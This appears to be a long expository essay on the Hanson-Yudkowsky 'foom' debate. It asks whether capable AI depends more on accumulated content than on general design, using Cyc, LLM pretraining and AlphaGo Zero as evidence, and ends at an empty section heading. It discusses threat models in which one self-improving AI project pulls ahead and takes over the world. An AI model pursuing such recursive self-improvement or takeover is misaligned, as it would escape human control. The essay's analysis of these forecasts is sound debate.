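# Robin Hanson on large language models: does AI need accumulated content more than new architecture?

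## What did Hanson mean in 2008 by content mattering more than architecture?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from an enormous body of human writing. Their success has revived an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, held that a capable AI would need a vast stock of slowly accumulated knowledge, and that a few insights into design would not let one project overtake the world. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a few such insights might well be enough. LLMs partly support both views, since they depend heavily on what people have written but are trained on it within months, using a fairly simple, general design.

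Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there at length, mostly in November and December 2008. In June 2011 they debated in person for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the live event. The Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided. Hanson gave this result little weight, since contrarians usually win such debates.

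Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version is better at making improvements, and within weeks or hours it is far more capable than anything else on Earth. Yudkowsky later accepted that a rise over two years would also count. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson, as Yudkowsky noted, objected to the idea that the growth would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought it quite likely that growth would speed up globally, across the whole economy, as firms bought, copied and improved on each other's AI. He gave less than a 1% chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

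### Content and architecture

Hanson's definitions came late, in a post of 7 December 2008. On page 355 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, a system's content is its "small modular features" and its architecture is its "most important, least modular features". Take a cook. That the oven runs hot, or that a pinch of sugar rescues this tomato sauce, is content, and the cook can pick up or forget either fact without disturbing the rest. How the cook learns from a failed dish, by tasting it, guessing at a cause and changing one thing next time, is architecture. It works on every dish, and a change to it would change nearly everything the cook does. (In machine learning the word usually means the layout of a neural network. Here it covers the general design of a mind, including how it learns and reasons.)

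Content also covers more than facts. Hanson complained that people took him to mean items like the capital of France, when he meant anything within the architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well. In 2011 he admitted that he would call "content" much of what Yudkowsky might call "architecture", because a million little pieces of architecture are more or less content. Yudkowsky counted knowing to look for causes in the world as architecture. So some of the dispute is about labels, and Hanson's thesis could become true by definition if every ability turns out to have many parts. The thesis still has substance because people can disagree about whether a mind needs many thousands of separate pieces or could get most of its ability from a handful of general ideas.

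### Hanson's argument

Hanson's argument started from what makes people useful. He told the Jane Street audience that employees are valuable largely because they have learned a particular job, from other people and from practice, and that general cleverness matters less than one might think.

Knowledge of that sort grows in small steps. Hanson's cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco in 1968. Engelbart meant his team to use its tools to build better tools, a kind of self-improvement, and he foresaw in detail what the tools would look like. But the team displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded on page 10 that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the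 comparison flabbergasting, because Engelbart's tools had not changed his engineers' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that did its thinking.

Hanson thought that powerful design insights exist but are rare. In AI research he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" (page 355). In his example, twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. But he thought that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that two to six orders of magnitude would take an AI from its critical point to advanced nanotechnology, with further growth after that. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would just reach the top of Yudkowsky's range.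 The calculation therefore settles little without knowing how much an AI has to improve by thinking alone.

If these premises hold, the conclusion about locality follows. Suppose many AI developers have paying customers, common standards and shared content, and their systems improve mainly by adding more and better content. The sector might grow very fast, but it would still be hard for one project to get far ahead, because it would have to match by itself everything the others produce and exchange. Hanson compared such a project to a new city in the desert with a better street plan than New York's. Few people would move there, since New York's value lies in the people already in it and the many specific things they do.

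This argument relies on the history of innovation, where every case involves human brains running at human speed. Yudkowsky objected that a pattern that depends on those brains need not continue once other kinds of minds are innovating. Hanson replied that concepts thousands of researchers have tried out on real economies are still a better guide than concepts one author has devised for this particular question.

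Hanson allowed an exception for brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. An emulation is useless until it is right, and then it works as well as the person, so everything that person knows would become available at once. If computing were cheap at that point, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies and gain a large lead.

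### Eurisko and Cyc

Within AI, Hanson relied mainly on the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko searched for useful rules of thumb and could modify its own. It made good progress and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and he attributed the stall to a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little. Hanson agreed with Lenat, and added that people who admire Lenat that much for building Eurisko should take the lesson he drew from it seriously.

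Lenat acted on the lesson with Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that his team had been building since 1984. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said that computers lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share and rely on. His team planned to enter this knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Lenat (1995) had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years.

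In 2008, Hanson still defended Cyc. He granted that it held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. But he thought no other source was nearly as large and integrated, and he expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. On page 341 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

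Yudkowsky proposed testing an AI system by replacing every English word in it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would lose most of its knowledge because the reader had been supplying the meaning of words like "Paris". Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin any person's ability to hold a conversation.

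By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc had much content and still did not learn fast (p. 497). Perhaps it needed more, he wrote, or perhaps Lenat had "sought the wrong content or format". Yudkowsky called the idea "incrementally more and more falsified". His criticism has some merit, since saying that a system needs more content can excuse almost any failure. But Cyc tested only one way to get content into a machine, typing it in as logical statements, and its disappointing results are stronger evidence against that method than against the need for content.

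### Yudkowsky's case for design

Yudkowsky's best evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species diverged about five million years ago, too recently in his view for evolution to have built much complex new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Chimpanzees have some content that people lack, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they don't surpass humans at any science. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. He concluded that a modest change of design had produced a species that gathers in hours the kind of content that natural selection took millions of years to build.

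Hanson used the genome to set a rough limit on how intricate that design could be. By his figures, the genome holds 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which is junk, and some thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body. He doubted that the brain embodied a thousand deep principles. In 2011 he guessed that AI researchers still lacked roughly ten insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred (p. 445). A few minutes later he suggested that one or two insights might be enough for an AI to pull ahead.

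Yudkowsky wrote on page 406 that intelligence is a matter of how much a mind can learn, not how much it already knows. A machine that ran the brain's kind of process a million times faster would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds, and it could take the content it wanted from the internet. He also read Hanson's history of small innovations differently, pointing out that chemistry and biology each have their own content but both use the experimental method. He argued on page 482 that Hanson could be right only if there is "no master trick to learning or producing content".

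Hanson attributed human dominance to culture. Language let humans accumulate insights socially, while other animals could accumulate them only through their genes. He argued that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to cross a threshold. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor trade with them, so the first species to cross the threshold kept all the gains. This is a decent explanation, but with it Hanson concedes that one change in how minds acquire content made an enormous difference. He doubted whether many more such changes remained to be found.

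### Four claims in one

People often treat Hanson's position as a single thesis. It contains at least four:

- (a) A capable AI needs a great deal of content.
- (b) That content must be gathered slowly, piece by piece.
- (c) General designs matter little by comparison.
- (d) Growth will therefore be global, with no one project far ahead.

Yudkowsky could accept much of (a), since the AI he describes also ends up with a lot of content. He disagrees with (b), because his AI gets that content by downloading it. Hanson himself gave up (b) in the case of brain emulations, where a machine acquires in one step what evolution and a lifetime put into a person's brain. Nor does (a) imply (c), because if a mind needs a great deal of content, a design that absorbs it faster becomes more valuable.

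The step to (d) is the least secure, because it also depends on how easily ideas and content leak between firms. At Jane Street, an audience member suggested that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast, interlinked database. If so, growth could still be global even if (c) were false, because rivals would soon pick up the idea. And one firm could keep a lead by guarding its content even if (a), (b) and (c) were all true. Hanson thought that many small innovations would leak in all directions and even out. That is plausible in an industry with mobile staff and common standards, but less so in one without them.

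### How developers build a large language model

An LLM starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. At first those numbers are random and its output is gibberish. In the first and broadest stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of mostly human-made text, often trillions of words and word fragments. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process. To keep the penalty low across encyclopedias, court rulings, recipes and computer code,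 the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles and some patterns of reasoning that nobody enters by hand.

After pretraining, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a reward for success makes the steps that led to it more likely in future. At this stage a model can learn things that no human text contains.

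The quantity of text is the obvious evidence for (a). The answer on (b) depends on whether one counts the centuries people took to write that text or the weeks or months a training run takes. The same general network and short training rule work for both French grammar and organic chemistry, which looks much like the master trick that would undermine Hanson's case under (c), although the trick yields little without the text. As for (d), rivals can follow because much of the text is public and the basic methods are published. But a large run is expensive, and a company can keep private its later training tasks and what its models learn from them.

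## How has Hanson described large language models since ChatGPT?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the following spring, people who feared AI were saying that a system like it might have killed everyone and that its makers had been irresponsible to release it. Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, answered them on 3 March. He wrote mostly about risk and said little about what LLMs are. He found the new chatbots impressive but thought it an odd moment to panic, because they were so unlike the AI that worried people. That AI improves itself, is good at almost everything, pursues plans of its own and hides its intentions, whereas the chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered questions. (Developers have since built agents on the same kind of model, so the contrast is weaker now.)

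Hanson also placed chatbots in a longer history of anxiety about automation. On Overcoming Bias he counted a burst of it roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon do all human work. That makes about three earlier false alarms, too few to predict much about the next burst.

Four days later he added a note that comes closer to how LLMs work. Some people, he wrote, think that a model trained to predict the next word fragment will match or beat humans if it gets enough data and hardware. With "action tokens", fragments that stand for doing something, the same method would cover many kinds of behaviour. Hanson neither endorsed nor disputed this, saying only that it would not be enough for foom. To even attempt foom, he said, the model would have to be very good at designing and testing alternatives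 to its own architecture, and it might still fail. This was milder than his response in 2008, when he called it fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, though he didn't mention the earlier remark.

One reader told Hanson that the writer Gwern Branwen had listed his failed predictions. Replying on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that Gwern had quoted nothing. He didn't recall denying that deep learning could scale at all, denying transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to improve at another), or saying that each problem needs its own heavily tailored algorithm. He did believe that brain emulations, or "ems", would exist one day, and didn't think anything had disproved that. The reply is partly fair, because his 2008 remark was about reaching human level, and a person can doubt that while accepting that bigger networks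 will do better than smaller ones. But anyone who read the 2008 remark at the time would have expected much less from LLMs than they delivered.

Another reader asked for a retrospective on the 2008 debate, and added that Yudkowsky thought events had vindicated him. Hanson could have claimed the same for himself, given how much human writing had gone into the chatbots, but he did not do so in the post or when he discussed data and knowledge in an interview that month. People who cite LLMs as confirmation of his content view are drawing that inference themselves.

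### Two ways to get knowledge

Hanson gives his clearest explanation of why LLMs work in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the writer and podcaster Richard Hanania. He said that when AI specialists look for something to automate, one of the main questions they ask is where there is a lot of data. AI has therefore done best in games, where a program can generate examples from the rules, and perhaps in fields like biochemistry, where it can simulate them. Text also qualifies, because the internet supplies it in bulk and a model can train by predicting what comes next. In this explanation, language is special only in that so much of it is available in machine-readable form.

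Hanson said that companies trying to apply AI have usually found that they have too little data for modern machine learning, and that most would do better with something like a linear regression, an old statistical method that fits a straight line and can work with few examples. A chain of ten bakeries, for instance, might want to forecast how many loaves to bake. Three years of daily sales would give it about 11,000 numbers, but much of what affects those sales, such as roadworks or a manager who always orders too much, isn't recorded in any database.

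Hanson concluded that future AI systems have two ways to gain power in the world. They can learn from data on the behaviour or thoughts of someone who already knows how it works. Or they can interact with the world themselves to find out what works, which takes a long time because the world is slow.

Pretraining is the first of these on a huge scale. It also makes Hanson's point about firms less discouraging. A bakery no longer has to train a model on its own 11,000 numbers. It can use one that has already learned from other people's writing about bread, weather and shopping, and give it a page or two about the ten shops. The firm still has to supply local facts, but far fewer of them. How quickly a model can learn from the world depends on the task. A computer can check a chess move or a small program in a fraction of a second, but a drug trial takes years. Hanson's remark about slowness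 applies to the drug trial but, as his own example of games shows, not to every task.

His discussion of nanotechnology shows why the difference matters. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things by placing every atom exactly where the designer wanted it. Hanson thought Drexler had shown that no law of physics forbids this. Such a machine would be easy to make with the help of another one, but nobody has the first. Hanson guessed that it might take at least another forty years. An AI might build the first one quickly if it could design it by calculation alone, but it would take much longer if it had to run experiments and learn from the failures. Yudkowsky had expected a self-improving AI to build one fairly early, so the two men disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments.

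Hanson made a similar point about the stock market. He said that most people who make money in markets do it by talking to others and using the information they pick up. If better algorithms were enough, he argued, a clever AI could end up owning everything just by trading.

### High and low knowledge

Hanson expects this contact to matter so much because of an idea from Lenat, whose lesson about knowledge he had already adopted in 2008. Lenat arranged concepts in a hierarchy from the abstract to the specific. Whatever a person learns belongs somewhere in it, and the more abstract it is, the more widely it applies. A fact about energy in general is useful in more places than a fact about coal, which is useful in more places than a fact about a certain kind of coal in a certain power plant.

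Hanson agreed with Lenat that the vast majority of useful knowledge is specific to a particular setting. The people who run a coal plant, for example, need some thermodynamics, but they also need to know where the pipes come in, who works which shift and what those people are like, none of which is useful at the next plant.

Hanson allowed that a piece of general knowledge counts for more than a piece of specific knowledge. But he held that the typical innovation is far down the hierarchy, and that weighting innovations by their impact moves the typical one up only a little. As an invented example, suppose engineers make 1,000 improvements that each save $1,000 at a single plant, 60 that suit a whole type of boiler and save $20,000 each, and two general discoveries that save $200,000 each. The three groups save $1 million, $1.2 million and $0.4 million. Almost every improvement is local,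 but if we add up the savings starting with the most local, we reach half the total, $1.3 million, among the boiler improvements. The two general discoveries save the most individually but account for less than a sixth of the total. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and Hanson gave none. His evidence was the history of technologies such as locomotives, whose speed and efficiency rose fairly steadily with an occasional jump.

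Knowledge about intelligence in general would sit near the top of the hierarchy, along with basic decision theory and basic facts about algorithms. Hanson accepted that learning such things helps with many other tasks. He questioned whether an AI could learn them faster by trying harder, or whether insights turn up more or less at random from all levels. He pointed out that twice as many researchers would not necessarily produce twice the economic growth, and inferred that researchers who ran twice as fast would not double it either. That inference is shaky, because extra researchers add less than their share partly by duplicating each other's work. A researcher who thinks faster doesn't have that problem, though she would still have to wait for her experiments.

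Hanania wasn't sure that specifics matter so much. He thought he would rather have the germ theory of disease than a surgeon's detailed knowledge of technique. Hanson answered that schools give a misleading impression because they mostly teach abstractions. Students then start work, discover that they hardly know anything and have to learn on the job.

He also gave the example of the steam engine, which people learned to build before thermodynamics explained why it worked. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the analysis that founded thermodynamics in 1824. The theory made it easier to invent new variations, but building an engine also takes other knowledge, such as the temperatures at which different materials melt. The ancient Greeks understood that steam exerts a force, but they had none of the other parts, so Hanson thought people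 blame them unfairly for not starting an industrial revolution. Similarly, people could foresee mobile phones long before chips and radio towers were cheap enough.

Hanson did not apply the steam engine example to LLMs, but it fits them quite well, since developers had working models long before anyone could explain in detail why they worked. It is less clear that the example supports his side, because the steam engine was itself a general design that later powered looms, ships and trains. The history shows that a working machine can come before the theory of it, but not that general designs matter little.

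### Brains, LLMs and old software

On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson and the host, Nathan Labenz, compared LLMs with ems, and compared human brains with legacy software. "Legacy software" is what programmers call an old system that still works but nobody wants to change. A bank's forty-year-old payments program may contain thousands of special rules, such as one for a tax that a country has since abolished or one for a branch with unusual opening hours, and the people who wrote them have retired. The bank keeps the program because a replacement would have to reproduce all those rules correctly.

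Hanson and Labenz also discussed rot in software and in the brain. A program rots as programmers patch it. Later patches come to depend on earlier ones, so every change makes the next one harder, and eventually it is easier to start over. Something like this seems to happen to people, who usually pick up a new language more easily at twenty than at seventy, although they know far more at seventy.

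Legacy software shows how valuable accumulated detail can be, but it is an awkward example of content in Hanson's modular sense, because changing one rule in a rotten program disturbs many others.

To extend the comparison, an em would be the old program copied whole onto a new machine, tangles included. An LLM is more like a new program written by someone who has studied a large amount of the old one's output. It reproduces much of what the old program did but may miss rules that seldom affect that output. LLMs do have a remedy for rot that brains lack. The content survives outside the network, so developers can discard an old network and train a new one on the same text within months, which nobody can do with a seventy-year-old's experience.

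Labenz and Hanson also discussed why chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to how AI will perform in the economy. This fits what Hanson told Hanania, since benchmarks usually cover tasks for which somebody has already collected the data.

### Culture or intelligence?

Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that an AI could increase. In 2011 he wrote a short parody about a person who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to get better at everything, including betterness theory, and soon rules the world. After Hanania read it aloud in 2023, Hanson explained that some abstractions correspond to something in the world that one can adjust, while others, like niceness, only describe how we react to the world. He granted that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, perhaps because their brains are bigger or faster. But he thought making oneself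 smarter is usually about as hard as it is for Walmart to make itself richer.

In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and argued, as he had in 2008, that culture rather than general intelligence explains why humans did so much better than other apes. As Shapira understood him, Hanson thinks human brains differ from ape brains chiefly in being better at absorbing culture, perhaps with a few other specific skills. Humans had their brains for something like half a million years before rapid progress began, so brains alone weren't enough. Hanson suggested that much of a big brain, possibly three quarters, is for analysing one's social situation. Growth depends on how fast people innovate and how fast innovations spread. He thinks the spreading matters more, and that apes that could copy each other well enough would also progress rapidly.

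Shapira objected, during the debate and in his commentary afterwards, that copying isn't enough to make someone a physicist, since an ape that could imitate physicists very well still might not invent the theory of relativity. He described culture as brains passing notes to each other, and thought it strange to credit it with Albert Einstein's special and general relativity when the work went on inside one brain. Someone in 1970, he added, could have argued that humans play chess well because they share books of openings and lessons from old games, but the program AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone. Shapira also argued that Hanson's emphasis on spreading ideas weakened Hanson's own case, since an idea could reach every part of one giant AI in under a millisecond.

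Shapira is right that someone has to produce what everyone else copies, but Einstein is not a clear example of this. General relativity needed a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out more than half a century earlier, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann had to show it to him. Someone equally gifted in 1605 would not have developed the theory. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games, but chess has complete and simple rules, so it is the kind of domain where Hanson expects AI to do well.

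LLMs pose some difficulty for Hanson's view of culture. If absorbing culture is what set humans apart, then a machine that absorbs a large part of human writing within months should matter a great deal, but in 2023 he did not treat LLMs that way. He could reply, based on the hierarchy of knowledge, that text holds only part of a culture. For example, nobody has described the coal plant's pipes or the temper of its night shift online. The strength of this reply depends on how much of this unwritten knowledge an AI needs, and how quickly it can learn it once it is working in the plant.

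### Ems after LLMs

Hanson has never assumed that future AI will look like LLMs. He told Hanania to imagine someone in 1500 who wants to prepare the world for the corporations, tanks and planes of the 20th century. That person could reason very abstractly or study the nearest available thing, perhaps a windmill. Hanson compares researchers who work out how to control LLMs to the person studying the windmill. He was already advising people to wait before ChatGPT came out. In September 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

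He returned to the subject in about 2026, ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, in an interview with Geoff Nielsen, Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*. He said the future of LLMs is hard to analyse because they could still become a vast range of things. Ems, or brain emulations, are easier to predict because we already know so much about human brains. He still gave ems a substantial chance of being the first AI to reach human level, but in the last few years he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the world he described in the book would arrive later than he had hoped.

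Hanson's loyalty to ems makes sense given his two ways to get knowledge. Emulating a brain is the most complete way to learn from someone who already knows the world, since the em would include even what that person never wrote down or could not put into words. But the forecast that ems will come first has become harder to defend, because nobody has emulated a human brain and LLMs have improved enormously since 2022. For ems to come first, LLMs would have to stall short of human level for a long time, perhaps because unwritten knowledge matters as much as Hanson thinks.

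His attitude to AIs in general has changed less. In April 2023 he wrote an essay for the magazine Quillette, and Arjun Panickssery (2023) published extracts from it in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*. Hanson asked why people are so ready to "other" AIs, or treat them as alien outsiders. He attributed this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grows because people know so little about what future AIs will be like. On 25 September 2026 he published a post called "Don't Other AIs", which he began by asking an LLM, Grok 4.6, to summarise how humans usually treat each other as outsiders. It was the only one of his twelve posts between 18 September and 26 October with AI in the title, and ten of the other eleven were about culture or morality.

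## Does pretraining on human text support or undermine the content view?

In March 2023 a reader asked Hanson for a retrospective, and someone else wrote one a few months later. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, reviews the predictions the two men made in their debate. To avoid picking out either man's best or worst remarks, the reviewer used only the collected debate and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged. The reviewer gave a point to whichever view would have left a believer less surprised by the following fifteen years.

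| Prediction, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees and Hanson doesn't | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| An improvement to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
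| Human content matters little compared with the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Yudkowsky probably never claimed it |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but the scoring rule is subjective. A year earlier Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), had warned that people can persuade themselves that events didn't surprise them almost as easily as they persuaded themselves of their views. Readers of the review scored the same events differently. One sided with Yudkowsky on whether AIs can easily exchange what they learn, because two language models can't simply swap knowledge, and a developer has to train one on the other's output. Another answered that averaging two networks' weights does work if they shared the early part of their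 training.

### Does a capable AI need a lot of content?

Davis recalled Hanson's forecast that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. He thought LLMs had pretty clearly falsified this, and he was right. But the failed forecast is odd evidence against the need for content, since the systems that overtook Cyc had far more of it.

The reviewer's evidence for the content view came from how developers build LLMs. Developers train them on a sizeable share of everything people have written, and they worry about the mixture, such as whether 5% or 15% of it should be computer code. Google's PaLM 2 paper listed 18 people under data, more than under architecture.

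Even so, the reviewer did not give Hanson the point. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had become superhuman at the board game Go without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky comes out ahead on content if future general AI resembles AlphaGo Zero, and Hanson does if it resembles GPT-4. The reviewer was unsure which it would resemble, and thought neither man had stated his position clearly enough to claim the evidence supported him. One commenter would have given Hanson the point because the most exciting systems of the day relied so heavily on imitating human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge.

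The leading general models still begin with pretraining on human text, and nobody has built a comparably general system without it. This is good evidence that using human content is the quickest way to build a capable AI, but weaker evidence that it is the only way, because developers already had the text and had little reason to try doing without it.

The reviewer also cited StarCraft II and Dota 2, video games that are messier than Go, as cases where AI needed to start by learning from human play. That is right about StarCraft II. But OpenAI's Dota 2 program began with random moves and learned from games against itself. Its designers instead supplied human knowledge by rewarding it for things good players track, such as money and kills.

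### Centuries of writing in a few months

The claim that content must be gathered slowly is harder to defend. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 44 million words a year and need nearly 23,000 years to read a trillion. A training run covers several trillion words in months. People took millennia to learn and write down what is in that text, but a machine doesn't have to repeat the process.

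Yudkowsky identified this weak point before LLMs made it obvious. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he guessed that Hanson might next argue that people took centuries to gather facts about the world, and that AIs could not absorb those facts quickly, even though people learn them from each other all the time. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it, which pretraining now provides for the written part of human knowledge.

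One of Hanson's own forecasts assumed that progress would accumulate slowly. He asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human level and estimated a timeline of about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who works on analogies, reported 5% progress in 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. In another comment on Jotto999's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described trying ten puzzles of the sort Mitchell had used on OpenAI's model of the time. One such puzzle asks what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". The model got nine right. It had picked up the skill from training on general text, without the centuries of work on analogies that Mitchell's rate implied.

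Findings about young children may make the problem worse for Hanson. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, summarised some from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of something like an IQ test, and outperform them only at learning from others. As McCluskey argued, this supports Hanson's account of why humans pulled ahead, but pretraining is also a way of learning from others, and a very fast one.

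A defender of Hanson could reply that the jump from no human text to nearly all of it can happen only once, because each new model trains on mostly the same text as the last. The 2023 reviewer already thought it reasonable to speculate that developers would run out of good text. Knowledge that nobody has discovered or written down has to come from another source.

Some knowledge is unwritten even in mathematics, where results are supposed to be published. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis recalled that he never wrote down his best theorem. He had already left academia for a start-up when he found it, so he added an informal remark to the final slide of his last invited talk and hoped that a younger mathematician would work it out properly. He later decided that announcing the result had removed the incentive to do so. No model could have learned his proof from text.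 A model that was good enough at mathematics might rediscover it by thinking, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal where the pipes run in a particular coal plant. The reply therefore works much better for local facts than for general ones.

### Did either man predict GPT-3?

Yudkowsky has claimed GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI introduced in 2020, as evidence for his view that general designs matter. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected developers to train systems for many separate domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky recalled having argued to Hanson that people can design cars without having a car-design area in their brains. He said GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

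The reviewer searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI able to do biology research about as well as a person could also learn many other jobs. That prediction is about breadth, and a broad system can be very complicated. He also expected a few deep insights to be enough, which sounds closer to the argument, but a system based on a few principles can still have many parts, as a rocket does. Hanson said in 2023 that he didn't recall denying that learning could transfer between tasks.

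So the charge is overstated, though GPT-3 does fit Yudkowsky's general outlook better than Hanson's. Christiano thought events had counted against Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team taking over the world, but he still favored Yudkowsky on whether AI would come from general engineering or from work on one domain at a time.

The history of AI research in the 2010s is awkward for both men. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern Branwen described rereading papers about systems with a dozen components that produced a small gain and then disappeared, beaten by a bigger version of a standard model. Gwern had once been interested in programs that search automatically for better network layouts, but now thought the computing power would have been better spent enlarging an ordinary network. Gwern attributed the progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. This account challenges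 anyone who expected AI to need many hand-built parts or expected cleverness to matter more than hardware.

Yudkowsky had expected cleverness to matter more, guessing in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996. The 2023 reviewer wrote that between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms made training about 44 times more efficient by one measure, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. A commenter objected that the figure of 44 came from a narrow test and exaggerated the general improvement, which would make the contrast even larger. Hanson deserves credit for writing in 2011 that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources. But computing power is separate from content, so its importance doesn't show that content matters more than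 design.

The answer also depends on what counts as design. Years of changes to network architecture mostly brought small gains, much as Hanson would have expected. But all those architectures rely on the same general learning method, and without it the text and chips would have been of little use.

### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of a machine learning without human content. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on games by human experts, which Satinder Singh, in *A big step for AI*, called an important caveat. AlphaGo Zero instead starts with random numbers in its network and learns by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the one the network first suggests. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the better move without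 searching and to predict the winner, which in turn improves the next search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played at a superhuman level.

Yudkowsky counted DeepMind's success at Go against Hanson. People had built up Go knowledge over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, and DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger player. DeepMind also hadn't needed components from an industry of specialised firms. Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than professionals, without any self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky had emphasised in 2008.

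Hanson replied within days that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Computers could already sort lists and fit lines to data better than people, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He argued that a team could race ahead of the world only with a system that worked across tasks about as varied as the whole economy. He expected such a system to combine many tools in complicated ways, with the details mattering more than the overall design. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both broad and capable, arguably including the human brain.

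This is a fair answer about Go, and it gave Hanson's critics a claim to test. LLMs are the first artificial systems broad enough to test it on. An engineer can write the general design of one in a fairly short program, which Hanson did not expect. Yet the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody can reduce to a few principles, which is the kind of detail he had in mind. The main disagreement is over where that detail has to come from. Hanson's argument for gradual, widely shared progress depends on many people having to work it out bit by bit. If a training run can supply it instead, AI can be as complex as he expects and still arrive quickly.

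Go also gives a rough idea of how much human players gain from each other. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post guessed that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, over a hundred times as many. Another commenter, ChristianKl, thought the number of games was a poor measure because players also solve Go problems and go over games together. But both pass one player's experience to another, which helps explain why a person needs fewer games. A third, entirelyuseless2, pointed out that everything a Go program needs is on the board, while someone who has never been to China has to learn about it from other people, as a general AI would.

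### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

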